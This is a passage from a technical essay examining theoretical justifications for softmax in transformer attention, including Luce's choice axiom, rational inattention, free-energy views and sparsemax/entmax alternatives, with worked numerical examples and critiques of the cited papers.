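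They also use the prior to explain attention sinks. When no token matches the query, the scores are nearly equal and the weights stay close to the prior. Suppose the prior gives three tokens 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With equal scores, the first token gets 0.8 of the attention and acts as the sink. If the second token's scaled score rises to 5 while the others stay at 0, the weights become about 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01, so the first token no longer absorbs most of the attention.

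A standard head has a uniform prior, so it has to produce this behaviour through its scores. Litman and Guo say that it typically does so by learning an unusually long key vector for the sink token, which combines the token's meaning and its role as a default in the same vector.

I hesitate to count GOAT's results in favour of standard attention. If a learned prior works better than a uniform one, then standard attention weights are the optimal solution to a problem that isn't the best one for the model to solve. The results instead support the optimisation problem as a tool for designing attention.

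### When scores are evidence

Litman interprets the formula with a prior as Bayes' rule, in which π is the belief before seeing the scores, exp(sᵢ/τ) is the likelihood, and the weights are the updated belief. Under this interpretation, the belief must be about some hypothesis, but the general theorem doesn't specify one.

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that softmax is Bayes-optimal for single-location regression, an artificial task where the correct answer depends on a single token at an unknown position. Softmax is optimal here because, at the right temperature, each token's attention weight equals its probability of being the relevant one.

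A simple case shows why an exponential appears. Suppose each token gives a noisy reading that follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is ν for the relevant token and 0 for the rest. If every position is equally likely to be the relevant one, Bayes' rule gives token i a probability proportional to exp(ν × readingᵢ). With ν = 1 and readings of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A larger ν means a clearer signal and acts like a lower temperature, so with ν = 2 the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

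I think this is the most informative optimality result for softmax because it starts from a prediction task rather than a reward for entropy. It gives the scores a meaning and explains what the temperature should be. But the result depends on the task. If the noise distribution had a different shape, the probabilities might not be a softmax of the readings, and in a language model, an attention head's task rarely involves exactly one relevant token.

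### How training changes the scores

Litman's other main result concerns backpropagation, the procedure that works out how the training loss would respond to a small change in each number in the network. Define a token's utility uⱼ as the rate at which the loss falls when the token's attention weight rises. Litman proved that the derivative of the loss L with respect to an attention score is

∂L/∂sⱼ = −(wⱼ/τ)(uⱼ − ū)

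where ū is the average utility, weighted by attention. Since training lowers the loss, it raises the score of a token whose utility is above average and lowers the score of one whose utility is below average.

Take weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, utilities of 1, 3 and 0, and a temperature of 1. The average utility is 1.4. The push on each score is then −0.27, +0.39 and −0.13, so the second token gains at the expense of the other two. (The actual changes come from adjusting the query and key matrices, which affect many scores at once.)

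The formula has the same form as a policy gradient, a method in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions to take. A policy gradient makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it is than the average action under the current policy. Subtracting the average is a standard way to reduce the noise that comes from trying only a few actions.

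Litman describes backpropagation through attention as a rational, variance-reduced learning rule. The algebra is right, but the description claims too much. A head averages over all the tokens instead of sampling one and observing a reward, and backpropagation computes the derivative exactly for the given text. The baseline, which is the average utility, therefore has no sampling noise to reduce. It appears in the formula because softmax weights must add to 1. Any softmax layer inside a network has a derivative of this form, whatever the network is learning.

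Still, the result shows one way scores can become related to the benefit of attending, as the rational inattention account requires, though it also shows that scores and benefits are different quantities. If the utilities in the example stayed at 1, 3 and 0, repeated updates would push the second token's weight towards 1 rather than to a compromise between utility and entropy, because the prediction loss doesn't reward entropy. In practice, the utilities change as the weights change, and the same matrices must work for many texts.

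The push is also proportional to the token's current weight wⱼ, so a token with a weight of 0.001 gets a push of only 0.01 even if its utility is 10 above average. A useful token that starts with a very low weight can therefore be slow to gain more.

Litman connects this to the optimisation problem through the value V(τ) from the previous section. The slope of V with respect to a token's score is the token's attention weight, and the way the slopes change gives the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply a distribution responds to its parameters. The ordinary gradient multiplies the utilities by this matrix. Natural gradient descent, which is designed to account for the geometry of distributions, multiplies the gradient by the matrix's inverse and so moves the scores in proportion to the utilities. The ordinary update therefore includes the distortion that the natural gradient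 is meant to remove, although Litman calls it "manifold-aware".

### Free energy

Several recent papers restate the same optimisation problem in terms of physics. A system's Helmholtz free energy is its average energy minus its temperature times its entropy, and a system at a fixed temperature settles into the state that minimises it. If a token's energy is the negative of its attention score, the free energy is the quantity in the short proof. Renaming the terms provides no new evidence about transformers, so the papers' value depends on what else they contain.

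Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, study attention that takes time to reach the softmax weights. The weights change in the direction that lowers free energy. If the token vectors stay fixed, any starting weights that are all positive converge to softmax. The log-odds between two tokens close a constant fraction of their remaining gap to the softmax value per unit of time. Starting from equal weights, the three-token example would pass through 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 when half of that gap has closed. If the token vectors keep changing, the weights lag behind softmax and reflect an average of past scores in which older scores count less.

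This extends the theory but describes a different mechanism from a standard attention head, which computes its softmax weights in one step and keeps no record of earlier weights.

Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, apply free energy to the head's output instead of its weights. They treat the current token as a particle, with every other token pulling on it like a spring. They prove that adding the head's output to the token's vector amounts to one step of gradient descent on the free energy. The proof requires the relevant vectors to have equal lengths and the value matrix to be a multiple of the product of the query and key matrices. They note that real attention layers learn their value matrices more freely. They also derive linear attention, which has no softmax, by choosing a different energy, so descending an energy function is not unique to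 softmax attention.

Alpay and Kilictas suggest that depth acts like cooling in trained models, because queries and keys that get longer in later layers would lower the effective temperature. To look for a sudden transition, they measured how far a few large entries dominate a token's vector in models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the measure jumped from about 0.69 to 0.90 at around 42% of the model's depth. An 11-billion-parameter model had a smaller jump, from 0.63 to 0.81, and the small models stayed below 0.75.

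The measurements don't test the cooling hypothesis directly, because Alpay and Kilictas computed them from token vectors rather than attention scores or weights. Parts of the model other than attention, such as the feed-forward layers, can also make a vector depend on fewer entries.

Kim (2026), in *Entropy-Generated Attention Beyond Softmax and Entmax*, draws more cautious conclusions from the physics. Kim replaces Shannon's entropy with other measures of spread and derives the optimal weights for each. Kaniadakis entropy gives every token some weight, but the weights of low-scoring tokens fall off much more slowly than under softmax. Other entropies produce sparse attention, which gives some tokens exactly zero weight. Kim treats softmax as a baseline, not as evidence that a network is in thermal equilibrium, and says that whether trained networks follow the physical principle is a separate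 empirical question.

The variational case shows that softmax is optimal if Shannon's entropy is the right measure of spread. Its main weakness is that it needs a reason to prefer Shannon's entropy other than that it leads to softmax. Derivations from choice axioms avoid this problem because they don't start from an entropy.

### Luce's axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, published in 1959, relates choices from a list of options A to choices from a shorter list B taken from it. As *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states it, the probability of choosing an option in B when all of A is available should equal the probability that the choice from A falls in B, times the probability of choosing that option when only B is available. Equivalently, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

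The three-token example satisfies the axiom. The first two tokens have weights of 0.665 and 0.245, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. If the third token is removed and the other scores stay the same, the weights become 0.731 and 0.269, and the odds don't change. In the axiom's original form, the first token's weight of 0.665 equals the chance of landing on either of the first two tokens (0.910) times 0.731.

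Luce's axiom concerns random choices, and an attention head doesn't choose. That turns out not to matter. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) applies the axiom to fixed shares, with the example of a legislator who divides attention between committees. The split between Finance and Budget should be the same whether or not Rules is also under consideration. The proof has three steps:

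1. Pick one option as a reference, and let u(i) be the odds of option i against it. By the axiom, these odds are the same in every list.
2. The share of each option in a list is therefore proportional to u(i).
3. The shares add to 1, so the share of option i is u(i) / Σⱼ u(j).

Writing each u(i) as the exponential of its logarithm turns this into softmax. No one has to maximise anything, and the proof doesn't use entropy.

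But the axiom only implies that the weights are the softmax of some set of numbers, which need not be the attention scores. Weights proportional to the square of each score would also satisfy it, as long as no score was zero. To get the exponential of the score itself, we need another requirement, such as that the odds between two positions depend only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same vector to every key would then leave the weights unchanged, because it shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount. It isn't obvious that a language model needs this property.

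Luce's axiom is also commonly called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that any model satisfying it is equivalent to a multinomial logit model, the economists' term for softmax choice. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives a related result that includes both the temperature and the prior. It considers someone whose choice probabilities change during deliberation. If these probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom at every moment, along with some conditions on how they change over time, they follow a softmax with a changing temperature and a constant bonus for each option. The bonuses disappear exactly when the options are alike before deliberation, much as equal default weights cancel in rational inattention.

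#### Random utility

Economists also derive softmax from noisy preferences. In this derivation, each option's utility is its score plus random noise, and the chooser picks the option with the highest utility. If the noise is independent across options and follows an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with scale τ, the probability of picking option i is exactly the softmax probability at temperature τ. The Gumbel distribution is a common approximation for the largest of many random quantities.

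With scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first option would have the highest noisy score in 66.5% of draws. An attention head adds no such noise, but its output equals the average value vector that such a chooser would retrieve over many draws. The derivation explains the exponential by assuming a particular noise distribution, and that assumption needs its own justification. Normally distributed noise would give fairly similar probabilities, but they wouldn't satisfy Luce's axiom in general.

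### From Luce's axiom to an attention head

The most ambitious derivation so far starts from a statistical model of language. Greco (2026), in *Emergence of the Transformer Architecture as the Score of Entropic Laws*, set out to explain the query, key and value matrices as well as softmax. (The "score" in the title is a statistician's term for the gradient of a log probability, and has nothing to do with attention scores.)

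#### Sentences without structure

Greco represents each token as a point on a sphere, which is reasonable because transformers normalise their token vectors. A sentence is a collection of such points, and a language is a probability distribution over sentences. The starting assumption, or prior, is that sentences have no structure. Their length is random, and each token is drawn independently and uniformly from the sphere, so earlier tokens do not help predict the next one.

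The next step is to measure some statistics of real sentences and find the distribution that matches their averages while staying as close as possible to the prior in KL divergence. The solution multiplies the prior probability of each sentence by the exponential of a weighted sum of its statistics. This is the maximum-entropy method that language researchers used in the 1990s. The resulting distribution depends on which statistics are chosen.

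#### Why adding up pairs isn't enough

A statistic that sums over single tokens leaves the tokens independent, so predicting from context requires one that involves at least pairs. The obvious candidates sum some function over all pairs of tokens in the sentence. Greco proved that these give no competition between keys, meaning that each earlier token affects the next one with a strength that doesn't depend on which other tokens are present. With the covariance, which measures how quantities vary together, the context matters only through the average of its token vectors.

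Exponentials alone don't solve the problem. If two tokens have unnormalised strengths of 7.4 and 2.7, adding a third with strength 1 doesn't change the first two. Under softmax, adding the third token lowers their weights from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.665 and 0.245.

Greco argues that language needs competition because a token's role depends on which other tokens it relates to. I find this plausible but not conclusive. The proof shows that sums over pairs lack competition, but not that a good model of language must have it, or that this competition must take the form of weights that add to 1.

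#### The query-key score

To introduce competition, Greco supposes that one key is chosen from the sentence for each query and that the choice probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom. The odds of choosing one key over another then depend only on the query and those two keys. By Luce's theorem, the probability of choosing key y for query x is proportional to exp(h(x, y)), where h is the same function for all sentences.

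So far h could be anything. Greco expands it in spherical harmonics, which are functions on a sphere arranged from simple to complicated, much as a Fourier series arranges waves by frequency. The simplest are constants, followed by linear functions. The parts of h then fall into three groups:

- Parts that depend only on the query cancel in softmax, because they multiply every key's strength by the same factor.
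- Parts that depend only on the key make some keys more popular with every query. Greco sets them to zero because they don't describe a relation between tokens.
- Parts that depend on both are relational, and the simplest of them is linear in each vector: xᵀΛy, where Λ is a matrix.

If we keep only this last part and write Λ as the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, we get the familiar dot product of a query vector and a key vector. The result has no separate temperature because Λ can absorb it.

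Greco says that stopping at the lowest order is a modelling choice, and that the simplest relational part of h need not be the largest. Dropping the key-only parts also has a drawback, because they are exactly what a head would need for an attention sink. Litman and Guo deliberately added a component of this kind to their prior.

The result also depends on Greco simplifying h and not its exponential. Keeping the simplest terms of exp(h) would give weights based on 1 + xᵀΛy, a form of linear attention. One reason to prefer Greco's choice is that the exponential is always positive. Another is that, as Greco proved, the resulting rule carries the least information among all rules with the same average product of query and key vectors. But this second reason relies on Shannon's measure of information, so Luce's axiom alone doesn't lead to a standard attention head.

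#### One masked head

Greco's sentence-level statistic is the average product of each token's vector and the softmax-weighted average of the vectors it attends to. Matching this statistic to real language introduces a second matrix, V, which serves as the value matrix. V doesn't have to be related to Λ, which is an advantage over the spring model of Ren and colleagues. Greco shows that the two matrices would be related if free energy were used as the statistic instead.

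In the version without word order, the gradient of the next token's log probability contains an attention head plus two unwanted terms. These terms appear because earlier tokens can attend to the new token and because the new token's attention weights shift as its vector changes. Greco removes them by recording each token's position, letting each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and pairing what each token attends to with the token that comes next.

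The last token of a sentence of n tokens then has a probability density proportional to

exp( yᵀVa / (n − 1) )

where y is the candidate token's vector and a is the softmax-weighted average that the previous token collects from the context. The gradient of the log of this density is 1/(n − 1) times the output of one causally masked attention head, projected so that the candidate stays on the sphere. If queries pick keys under several different rules, the result is a sum of several heads.

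The derivation gets an impressive amount of structure from a few assumptions, but its match with a real transformer is limited. The formula applies to the last token of a sentence whose length is known, while a text generator predicts every token without knowing where the text will end. A standard attention head also has no counterpart to the factor 1/(n − 1). For the same V and a, this factor would give the context one hundredth as much influence on the log probabilities at the end of a 1,001-token sentence as at the end of an 11-token one.

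#### Depth and the feed-forward layers

One can generate a token from this distribution by starting with a candidate vector and repeatedly moving it along the gradient, adding a little random noise, and returning it to the sphere. Each round closely resembles part of a transformer layer, which adds the attention output to a running total and normalises the result.

Greco acknowledges two gaps in the derivation. The head's output depends only on the context, so it stays the same in every round. In a real transformer, each layer has its own matrices and recalculates attention from token vectors that the previous layer has changed. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why stacking layers helps.

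The procedure also includes random noise, which an ordinary transformer layer lacks, and has no feed-forward network. Greco suggests that the feed-forward network plays the role of the noise, and calls this identification heuristic. The suggestion relies on a result about feed-forward networks with random weights, as they are before training. Training gives the weights a lot of structure, so the suggestion is hard to accept for a trained model.

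Greco also keeps Λ fixed for most of the analysis. The paper proposes choosing the matrix Λ whose statistic is hardest to reproduce with structureless sentences, but leaves this principle's statistical properties open.

### Fixed vectors and changing words

A softmax head satisfies Luce's axiom automatically. The odds between tokens i and j are exp((sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ), which depend only on the query and the two keys, so masking a third token (setting its score to minus infinity) can't change them. Checking the axiom on a head's own vectors would therefore only test the arithmetic. The problems that economists have found with the axiom, such as its treatment of duplicates, also apply to the head.

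The guarantee doesn't extend to words. After the first layer, a word's vector contains information from other words in the text. In "the bat flew over the fence", adding "baseball" before "bat" can change the vector for "bat", and so the keys that later layers compute from it. The vectors for later words, including the one that produces the query, can change too. The odds between "bat" and "fence" may then shift even though every head still uses softmax. In the classic design, this can also happen in the first layer, because inserting a word changes the position of every word after it.

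Adding words at the end of the text doesn't change the keys of earlier tokens, because those tokens can't attend to later ones. But the newest token supplies a new query, so the odds between two earlier words may differ from those under the previous query.

So a language model can violate Luce's axiom at the level of words while every head satisfies it exactly. Greco's derivation assumes that tokens are fixed points on the sphere and that h is the same function for all sentences. These assumptions fit a single layer much better than a deep network, where each layer changes the vectors.

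## The case that the correspondence explains little

The rational inattention account and the derivations without an agent both rely on the proof that softmax weights solve an optimisation problem. A sceptic can accept the proof but deny that it explains anything about attention, because every set of positive weights, however unreasonable, solves a problem of the same kind.

### Any weights are optimal for some scores

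Suppose someone weights the words "the", "cat" and "slept" by their number of letters. The weights are 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11, or about 0.273, 0.273 and 0.455. Let each word's score be the temperature times the logarithm of its weight. At a temperature of 8, the scores are −10.39, −10.39 and −6.31. Softmax divides these scores by 8, exponentiates them and normalizes the results, which returns the original weights because they already add to 1. By the variational proof, the letter-count weights are therefore the unique best trade-off between average score and entropy for these scores and this temperature.

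Any positive attention weights that sum to one are optimal for some set of scores at any temperature τ, because setting sᵢ = τ log wᵢ makes exp(sᵢ/τ) equal to wᵢ. For example, scores of −1.30, −1.30 and −0.79 with τ = 1 make weights of about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45 optimal, and doubling both the scores and τ leaves the same weights optimal. The weights alone therefore don't determine the scores or how heavily information processing is penalized.

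A head's attention weights are bound to be optimal, whether we read its scores from the model or infer them from the weights. The model's scores are dot products that anyone with access to it can read, not values invented afterwards to fit the weights. But the weights are optimal for those scores only because the transformer's designers used softmax to turn scores into weights. If we infer the scores from the weights instead, the construction above guarantees that the weights are optimal.

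The full rational inattention problem, with its states and default weights, has the same weakness. Suppose wet and dry days are equally likely, and someone carries an umbrella on 90% of wet days and 40% of dry ones. The default weights are then 0.65 for carrying it and 0.35 for leaving it at home. With λ = 1, these habits are exactly optimal if carrying the umbrella is worth 1.58 more than leaving it at home on wet days and 1.02 less on dry days. Carrying it on 10% of wet days and 60% of dry ones is also exactly optimal if carrying it is instead worth 1.58 less on wet days and 1.02 more on dry days.

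In general, we can set each option's payoff in each state to λ log(Pᵢ/P⁰ᵢ). Theorem 1 then holds. The other conditions for an optimal strategy also hold, because the definition of a default weight makes Pᵢ/P⁰ᵢ average 1 over states. An economist could reject the second umbrella story only with independent knowledge of payoffs, such as that most people prefer to stay dry.

### Sparsemax and entmax

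Softmax is optimal when the regulariser is Shannon's entropy, and other regularisers lead to other weights. The best-known alternative is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, defined as the set of weights closest to the scaled scores in ordinary straight-line distance. Writing zᵢ for the scaled scores, this is the same as maximising

Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ − ½ Σᵢ wᵢ²

so the penalty for concentrated weights is half the sum of their squares. The solution subtracts a threshold c from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

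wᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − c)

where c is the number that makes the weights add to 1. For scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, c is 1 and the weights are (1, 0, 0). Martins and Astudillo proved that the top token takes all the weight whenever its lead is at least 1, and the example sits exactly at that limit. Doubling the temperature lowers the scaled scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weights become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

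Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, found a whole family of formulas between softmax and sparsemax. They used the Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of Shannon's with an adjustable parameter α:

H_α(w) = Σᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ^α) / (α(α − 1))

Maximising the average scaled score plus this entropy gives α-entmax. As α approaches 1, the entropy becomes Shannon's and the weights become softmax. At α = 2 the entropy is ½(1 − Σᵢ wᵢ²), which differs from the squared penalty only by a constant, so the weights are sparsemax. For any α above 1, the solution is

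wᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − c)^(1/(α−1))

and low-scoring tokens can get exactly zero weight. As *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) points out, this amounts to replacing softmax's exponential with a "deformed" exponential whose shape depends on α.

The table compares three members of the family on the example. Each entry is the average scaled score plus the entropy named at the top of the column.

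| Attention weights | Shannon (α = 1) | Tsallis (α = 1.5) | Tsallis (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax: 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | **2.41** | 1.99 | 1.82 |
| 1.5-entmax: 0.831, 0.169, 0 | 2.29 | **2.06** | 1.97 |
| Sparsemax: 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | **2.00** |

Ignoring two of the three tokens is optimal for the sparsemax problem, just as the softmax weights are optimal for the softmax problem. Litman derives all three formulas from one template by changing only the regulariser, and presents this as a way to design attention mechanisms. The template is useful for that, but it undermines the claim that optimality justifies softmax in particular.

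The reverse construction is even simpler for sparsemax. Sparsemax picks the weights closest to the scores, so it leaves scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 unchanged because they are already positive and add to 1. Someone who saw only the weights couldn't tell whether they came from sparsemax on those scores or from softmax on 2, 1 and 0.

Performance might still favour Shannon's entropy, but the evidence from early experiments is mixed. Peters and colleagues trained recurrent networks with attention to inflect words, for example to turn "draw" into "drawn". With a softmax output layer and large training sets, average accuracy was 93.2% for softmax attention, 92.3% for 1.5-entmax and 91.0% for sparsemax. With smaller training sets, the figures were 82.6%, 83.2% and 83.1%. When the output layer used 1.5-entmax and the training sets were large, 1.5-entmax attention was slightly more accurate than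 softmax attention, at 94.44% against 94.36%. These networks weren't transformers, so the results are weak evidence about which formula is best for a modern language model, but they show that a network can learn to use attention weights that are optimal for a different problem.

### Different mechanisms, same probabilities

Even if we knew that a person's choices followed softmax exactly, we wouldn't know why. The Gumbel-noise derivation already gives one explanation that doesn't involve limited information processing, and Fosgerau and colleagues proved a much more general equivalence for additive random utility models. These models add noise to fixed utilities, as that derivation does, but allow many other kinds of noise, including noise correlated across options. The noise must have finite means and a continuous joint distribution that covers all possible values and doesn't depend on the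 fixed utilities.

They proved that for every such model, and every prior over the fixed utilities, some rational inattention model gives the same choice probabilities. That model's information cost comes from a "generalised entropy", which they construct from the average utility of the best option. When the noise is Gumbel, the generalised entropy is Shannon's entropy. The converse also holds for costs of this type, as long as options the agent never takes get a utility of minus infinity.

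The inattentive traveller from earlier takes a fast bus with probability 0.88 and a slow one with probability 0.50. A random-utility economist could explain the same probabilities with different payoffs and no limit on attention, by describing the traveller as perfectly informed, with Gumbel noise of scale 0.5 in their tastes and a fixed liking for buses worth 0.41.

The theorem doesn't cover every cost. Fosgerau and colleagues give an exception, built from the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, and leave open how choices under such costs would differ from those of random utility models.

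They also show that the cost function affects how often the agent chooses each option, even when the options look alike in advance. Their agent faces five options whose payoffs are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. With a Shannon cost, it chooses each option 20% of the time on average. If the cost instead puts three options in one group and two in another, so that learning about one option helps with others in its group, the averages become 22.1% for each option in the larger group and 16.9% for each in the smaller one. The agent also finds the best option more often (35.5% of the time instead of 28.3%), but some improvement is expected because this cost never exceeds the Shannon cost for the same choice probabilities. Exchangeable options are therefore guaranteed equal default weights only if the cost also treats them alike.

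Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, start from the choices instead of the mechanism. They ask when someone's choices from many different lists of options maximise

Σᵢ [uᵢpᵢ − c(pᵢ)]

where the utilities u and the convex cost function c are the same for every list. Assuming that every available option has a positive probability, and that we observe choices from all lists of two and three options, they prove that such a representation exists exactly when the choices satisfy a weakened form of Luce's axiom. The odds between two options may change from list to list, but some fixed rescaling of the probabilities must make them constant. Luce's axiom itself is the case with no rescaling, and the cost is then proportional to p log p, which gives softmax.

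The theorem allows c to represent something other than the effort of processing information, such as the effort of avoiding slips or a preference for randomising. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that c could also come from pessimism. In this version, the agent doesn't know its true utilities and imagines that Nature will add an adjustment to each one, choosing the adjustments to hurt the agent but incurring a penalty for making them low. Nature does best by putting the high adjustments on options that the agent rarely picks, so the agent spreads its choices. Suppose the utilities are 2, 1 and 0, the penalty is the one that corresponds to softmax, and the agent picks the options with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Nature then adds 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which makes every option worth 2.41, so the agent has no reason to change its probabilities.

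The theories differ in other cases. Random utility models with independent normal noise can produce choices that no perturbed utility model of this kind matches, and some perturbed utility models produce choices that no random utility model matches. Both kinds of model can produce softmax, so it is an especially poor clue to the mechanism. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, add another near-equivalence, between random utility models and attribute rules, which extend Luce's model with random preferences over the attributes of options.

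An attention head is known to compute exponentials and divide each by their sum. It doesn't add noise, acquire signals or model an opponent, so the theories that assume these steps can be true of it only in the "as if" sense. The weights give no reason to prefer one of these theories to another.

### What choices reveal about the cost of information

Economists can reply that rational inattention makes strong predictions once we know the payoffs. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, worked out which behaviour distinguishes a Shannon cost from other information costs. They assume an ideal observer who knows the payoffs and the prior, and sees how often the agent takes each action in each state, across all possible decision problems. The observer has to see the state because someone who takes each of two actions half the time could know the state perfectly or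 could be flipping a coin.

The theorem by Caplin and colleagues covers a broad class of costs. Each cost is the average of a convex function of the agent's beliefs after learning, minus the function's value at the prior. Using the negative of Shannon's entropy gives mutual information, and using a Tsallis entropy gives another cost in the class. Within this class, choices reveal a Shannon cost if and only if they satisfy an axiom called Invariance under Compression, which requires that merging states with identical payoffs leave the choices unchanged.

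The umbrella carrier shouldn't care whether rain comes from the east or the west. A Shannon agent carries the umbrella equally often in both kinds of rain, and its behavior doesn't change if easterly rain becomes more common while the total chance of rain stays the same. An agent with another cost function in the class might notice easterly rain more easily and be better prepared for it.

This answers the reverse construction well and shows that the regulariser has observable consequences. If we know that people want to stay dry, someone who carries an umbrella mainly on dry days violates the theory, whatever scores we choose. But the theorem only describes the behaviour a Shannon cost would produce, and doesn't show that any particular agent has one. Caplin and colleagues describe the Shannon model as an ideal, and cite experiments in which people depart from it, for instance by finding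 some states easier to tell apart than others.

The result that singles out Shannon also depends partly on the restriction to their class of costs. *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) studies a generalisation of mutual information that replaces KL divergence with the related Rényi divergence. These costs also satisfy invariance but fall outside the class, so invariance alone doesn't single out Shannon. Unlike a Shannon agent, an agent with one of these costs may find it optimal to learn with certainty that some event has occurred.

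Csaba also identifies a testable feature of the Shannon cost, which concerns the ratio of a state's probability after one action to its probability after another. A small rise in the first action's payoff in that state, measured in units of the information cost, raises this ratio by the same percentage however large the gap between the two actions' payoffs already was, whether $1 or $1 million in Csaba's example. A head's weights respond to its scores in the same proportional way, but this follows from the formula and is not a finding about how the head responds to incentives.

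*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) starts from a different set of five axioms, about the cost of learning the state perfectly, and arrives at a different measure of uncertainty from Shannon's. The strength of an axiomatic justification therefore depends on how well its axioms fit the system in question. Checking that fit for an attention head would require knowing the payoff from attending to each token in many situations. An experimenter can set payoffs when offering choices to a whole language model, but has no comparable way to set them for one of its heads.

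### Mutual information from the scoring of forecasts

Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, defend the regulariser more directly. They derive mutual information from requirements on how to score probability forecasts:

- **Locality:** the score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened.
- **Strict propriety:** a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs.
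- **Aggregation coherence:** forecasting in stages, such as first the continent and then the country, earns the same total as forecasting the country directly.

They prove that only the logarithm of the probability meets all of these requirements, apart from a change of scale and an added term that doesn't depend on the forecast. Suppose a forecast gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second one happens. Its direct score is log 0.3. It can also be scored in two stages. The forecast gives 0.5 to "second or third" and then, once the first is ruled out, 0.6 to the second, and log 0.5 + log 0.6 is also log 0.3. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors, is 0.78 when calculated directly and 0.82 in two stages, so it fails this test.

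Mutual information is then the average improvement in the log score from letting reports vary with the state instead of using their overall distribution every time. Polson and Zantedeschi subtract a multiple of it from expected utility and recover the formula in Theorem 1.

This is a better reason to use Shannon's measure than the fact that it leads to softmax. But the requirements only concern how forecasts are scored, and none of them implies that information should carry a penalty. Someone could accept the log score and still think that telling 49 balls from 51 should carry a larger penalty than telling 10 from 90. Polson and Zantedeschi say that their result is conditional on their axioms and doesn't make other penalties invalid.

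The derivation also does not yield plain softmax, because its solution has a baseline that must equal the average choice probabilities, as the default weights do in rational inattention. Polson and Zantedeschi present plain softmax as the discrete-choice case and say that it satisfies Luce's axiom because the log score is coherent. But plain softmax requires equal baseline probabilities, and the odds can still violate Luce's axiom if the baseline changes with the list of options.

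The argument fits a language model's output better than its attention. Training grades the model's next-token forecasts by the log score, so the requirements describe something that happens there. Attention weights usually aren't forecasts of anything, and nothing grades them directly. The exceptions are artificial tasks like single-location regression, where the ideal weights are probabilities.

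### Scores that stay fixed

The letter-counting example works because we can pick new scores for each set of weights. If the same scores must apply in different contexts, the weights in one context constrain those in another. For example, weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 could come from softmax or, with different scores, from sparsemax. If we remove the third token and keep the other scores, softmax gives 0.731 and 0.269. Sparsemax divides the third token's weight equally between the other two, giving 0.710 and 0.290.

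Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the available options are varied enough to produce every combination of choice probabilities, the choices determine both the utilities and the cost function, up to changes that don't affect behaviour. So the cost function, or regulariser, isn't arbitrary when we are studying an unknown chooser with stable utilities. For an attention head, we already know the formula because it is in the code.

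The dot product also restricts which weights a head can produce. In a text of 1,000 tokens with dₖ = 64, a head's queries and keys contain 128,000 numbers. The weights in a text generator have 499,500 degrees of freedom, since the token in position t has t weights that must add to 1. The head therefore can't produce most of the possible tables of weights, even though the reverse construction makes every table optimal for some scores. But this limit comes from the short vectors, and a sparsemax head would face a similar one, so it isn't evidence of limited information processing.

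Fixed scores also don't have to measure anything useful. If a head gave its highest scores to the tokens that helped prediction least, its weights would still satisfy Luce's axiom and still be the unique optimum for those scores.

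## Does a head face the problem of a rationally inattentive agent?

Because so many theories lead to softmax, the case for rational inattention depends on whether a head faces the problem that theory describes. In the theory, an agent doesn't know what its options are worth and must use limited attention to find out. An attention head already has a score for every token before it assigns any weight. The table compares the two problems.

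| | Rationally inattentive agent | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each option or token | Payoff, set by the world | Attention score, computed with learned matrices |
| State | Unknown, but the agent can buy signals about it | The text so far, with every key available |
| Default weights | Chosen by the agent, and equal to its average choice probabilities | Equal for all tokens |
| Penalty | λ per nat of mutual information | τ per nat of KL divergence from equal weights |
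| Result | One option | A blend of all the value vectors |

How closely scores track benefits depends on training. The other differences follow from the definitions.

The last row weakens the link between spread-out weights and costly information. An agent that takes one option gets an expected payoff equal to the average of the options' payoffs, weighted by its choice probabilities. A head returns a weighted average of vectors, which can be more or less useful than the individual vectors are on average. Suppose the later layers need the number 5, and two tokens carry the numbers 0 and 10. Either token alone is off by 5, but equal weights give 5, so the best weights are spread out even if information is free.

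### Entropy is a bonus

Nguyen and Zhu call the entropy of the weights an information cost, and say that a head without this cost is fully rational. But the problem they give adds the entropy term instead of subtracting it. In the three-token example with a temperature of 8, the average score is 12.60 and the entropy term adds 6.66, for a total of 19.26.

If entropy were a penalty, putting all the weight on the top token would beat softmax at any positive temperature. That choice has zero entropy and keeps its full score of 16, while subtracting the entropy term of 6.66 leaves the softmax weights with 5.94.

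As explained earlier, rewarding entropy amounts to penalising KL divergence from equal weights, which is 0.27 nats in the example. That divergence is the penalty that fits the formula, and Litman and Guo also read the entropy term this way.

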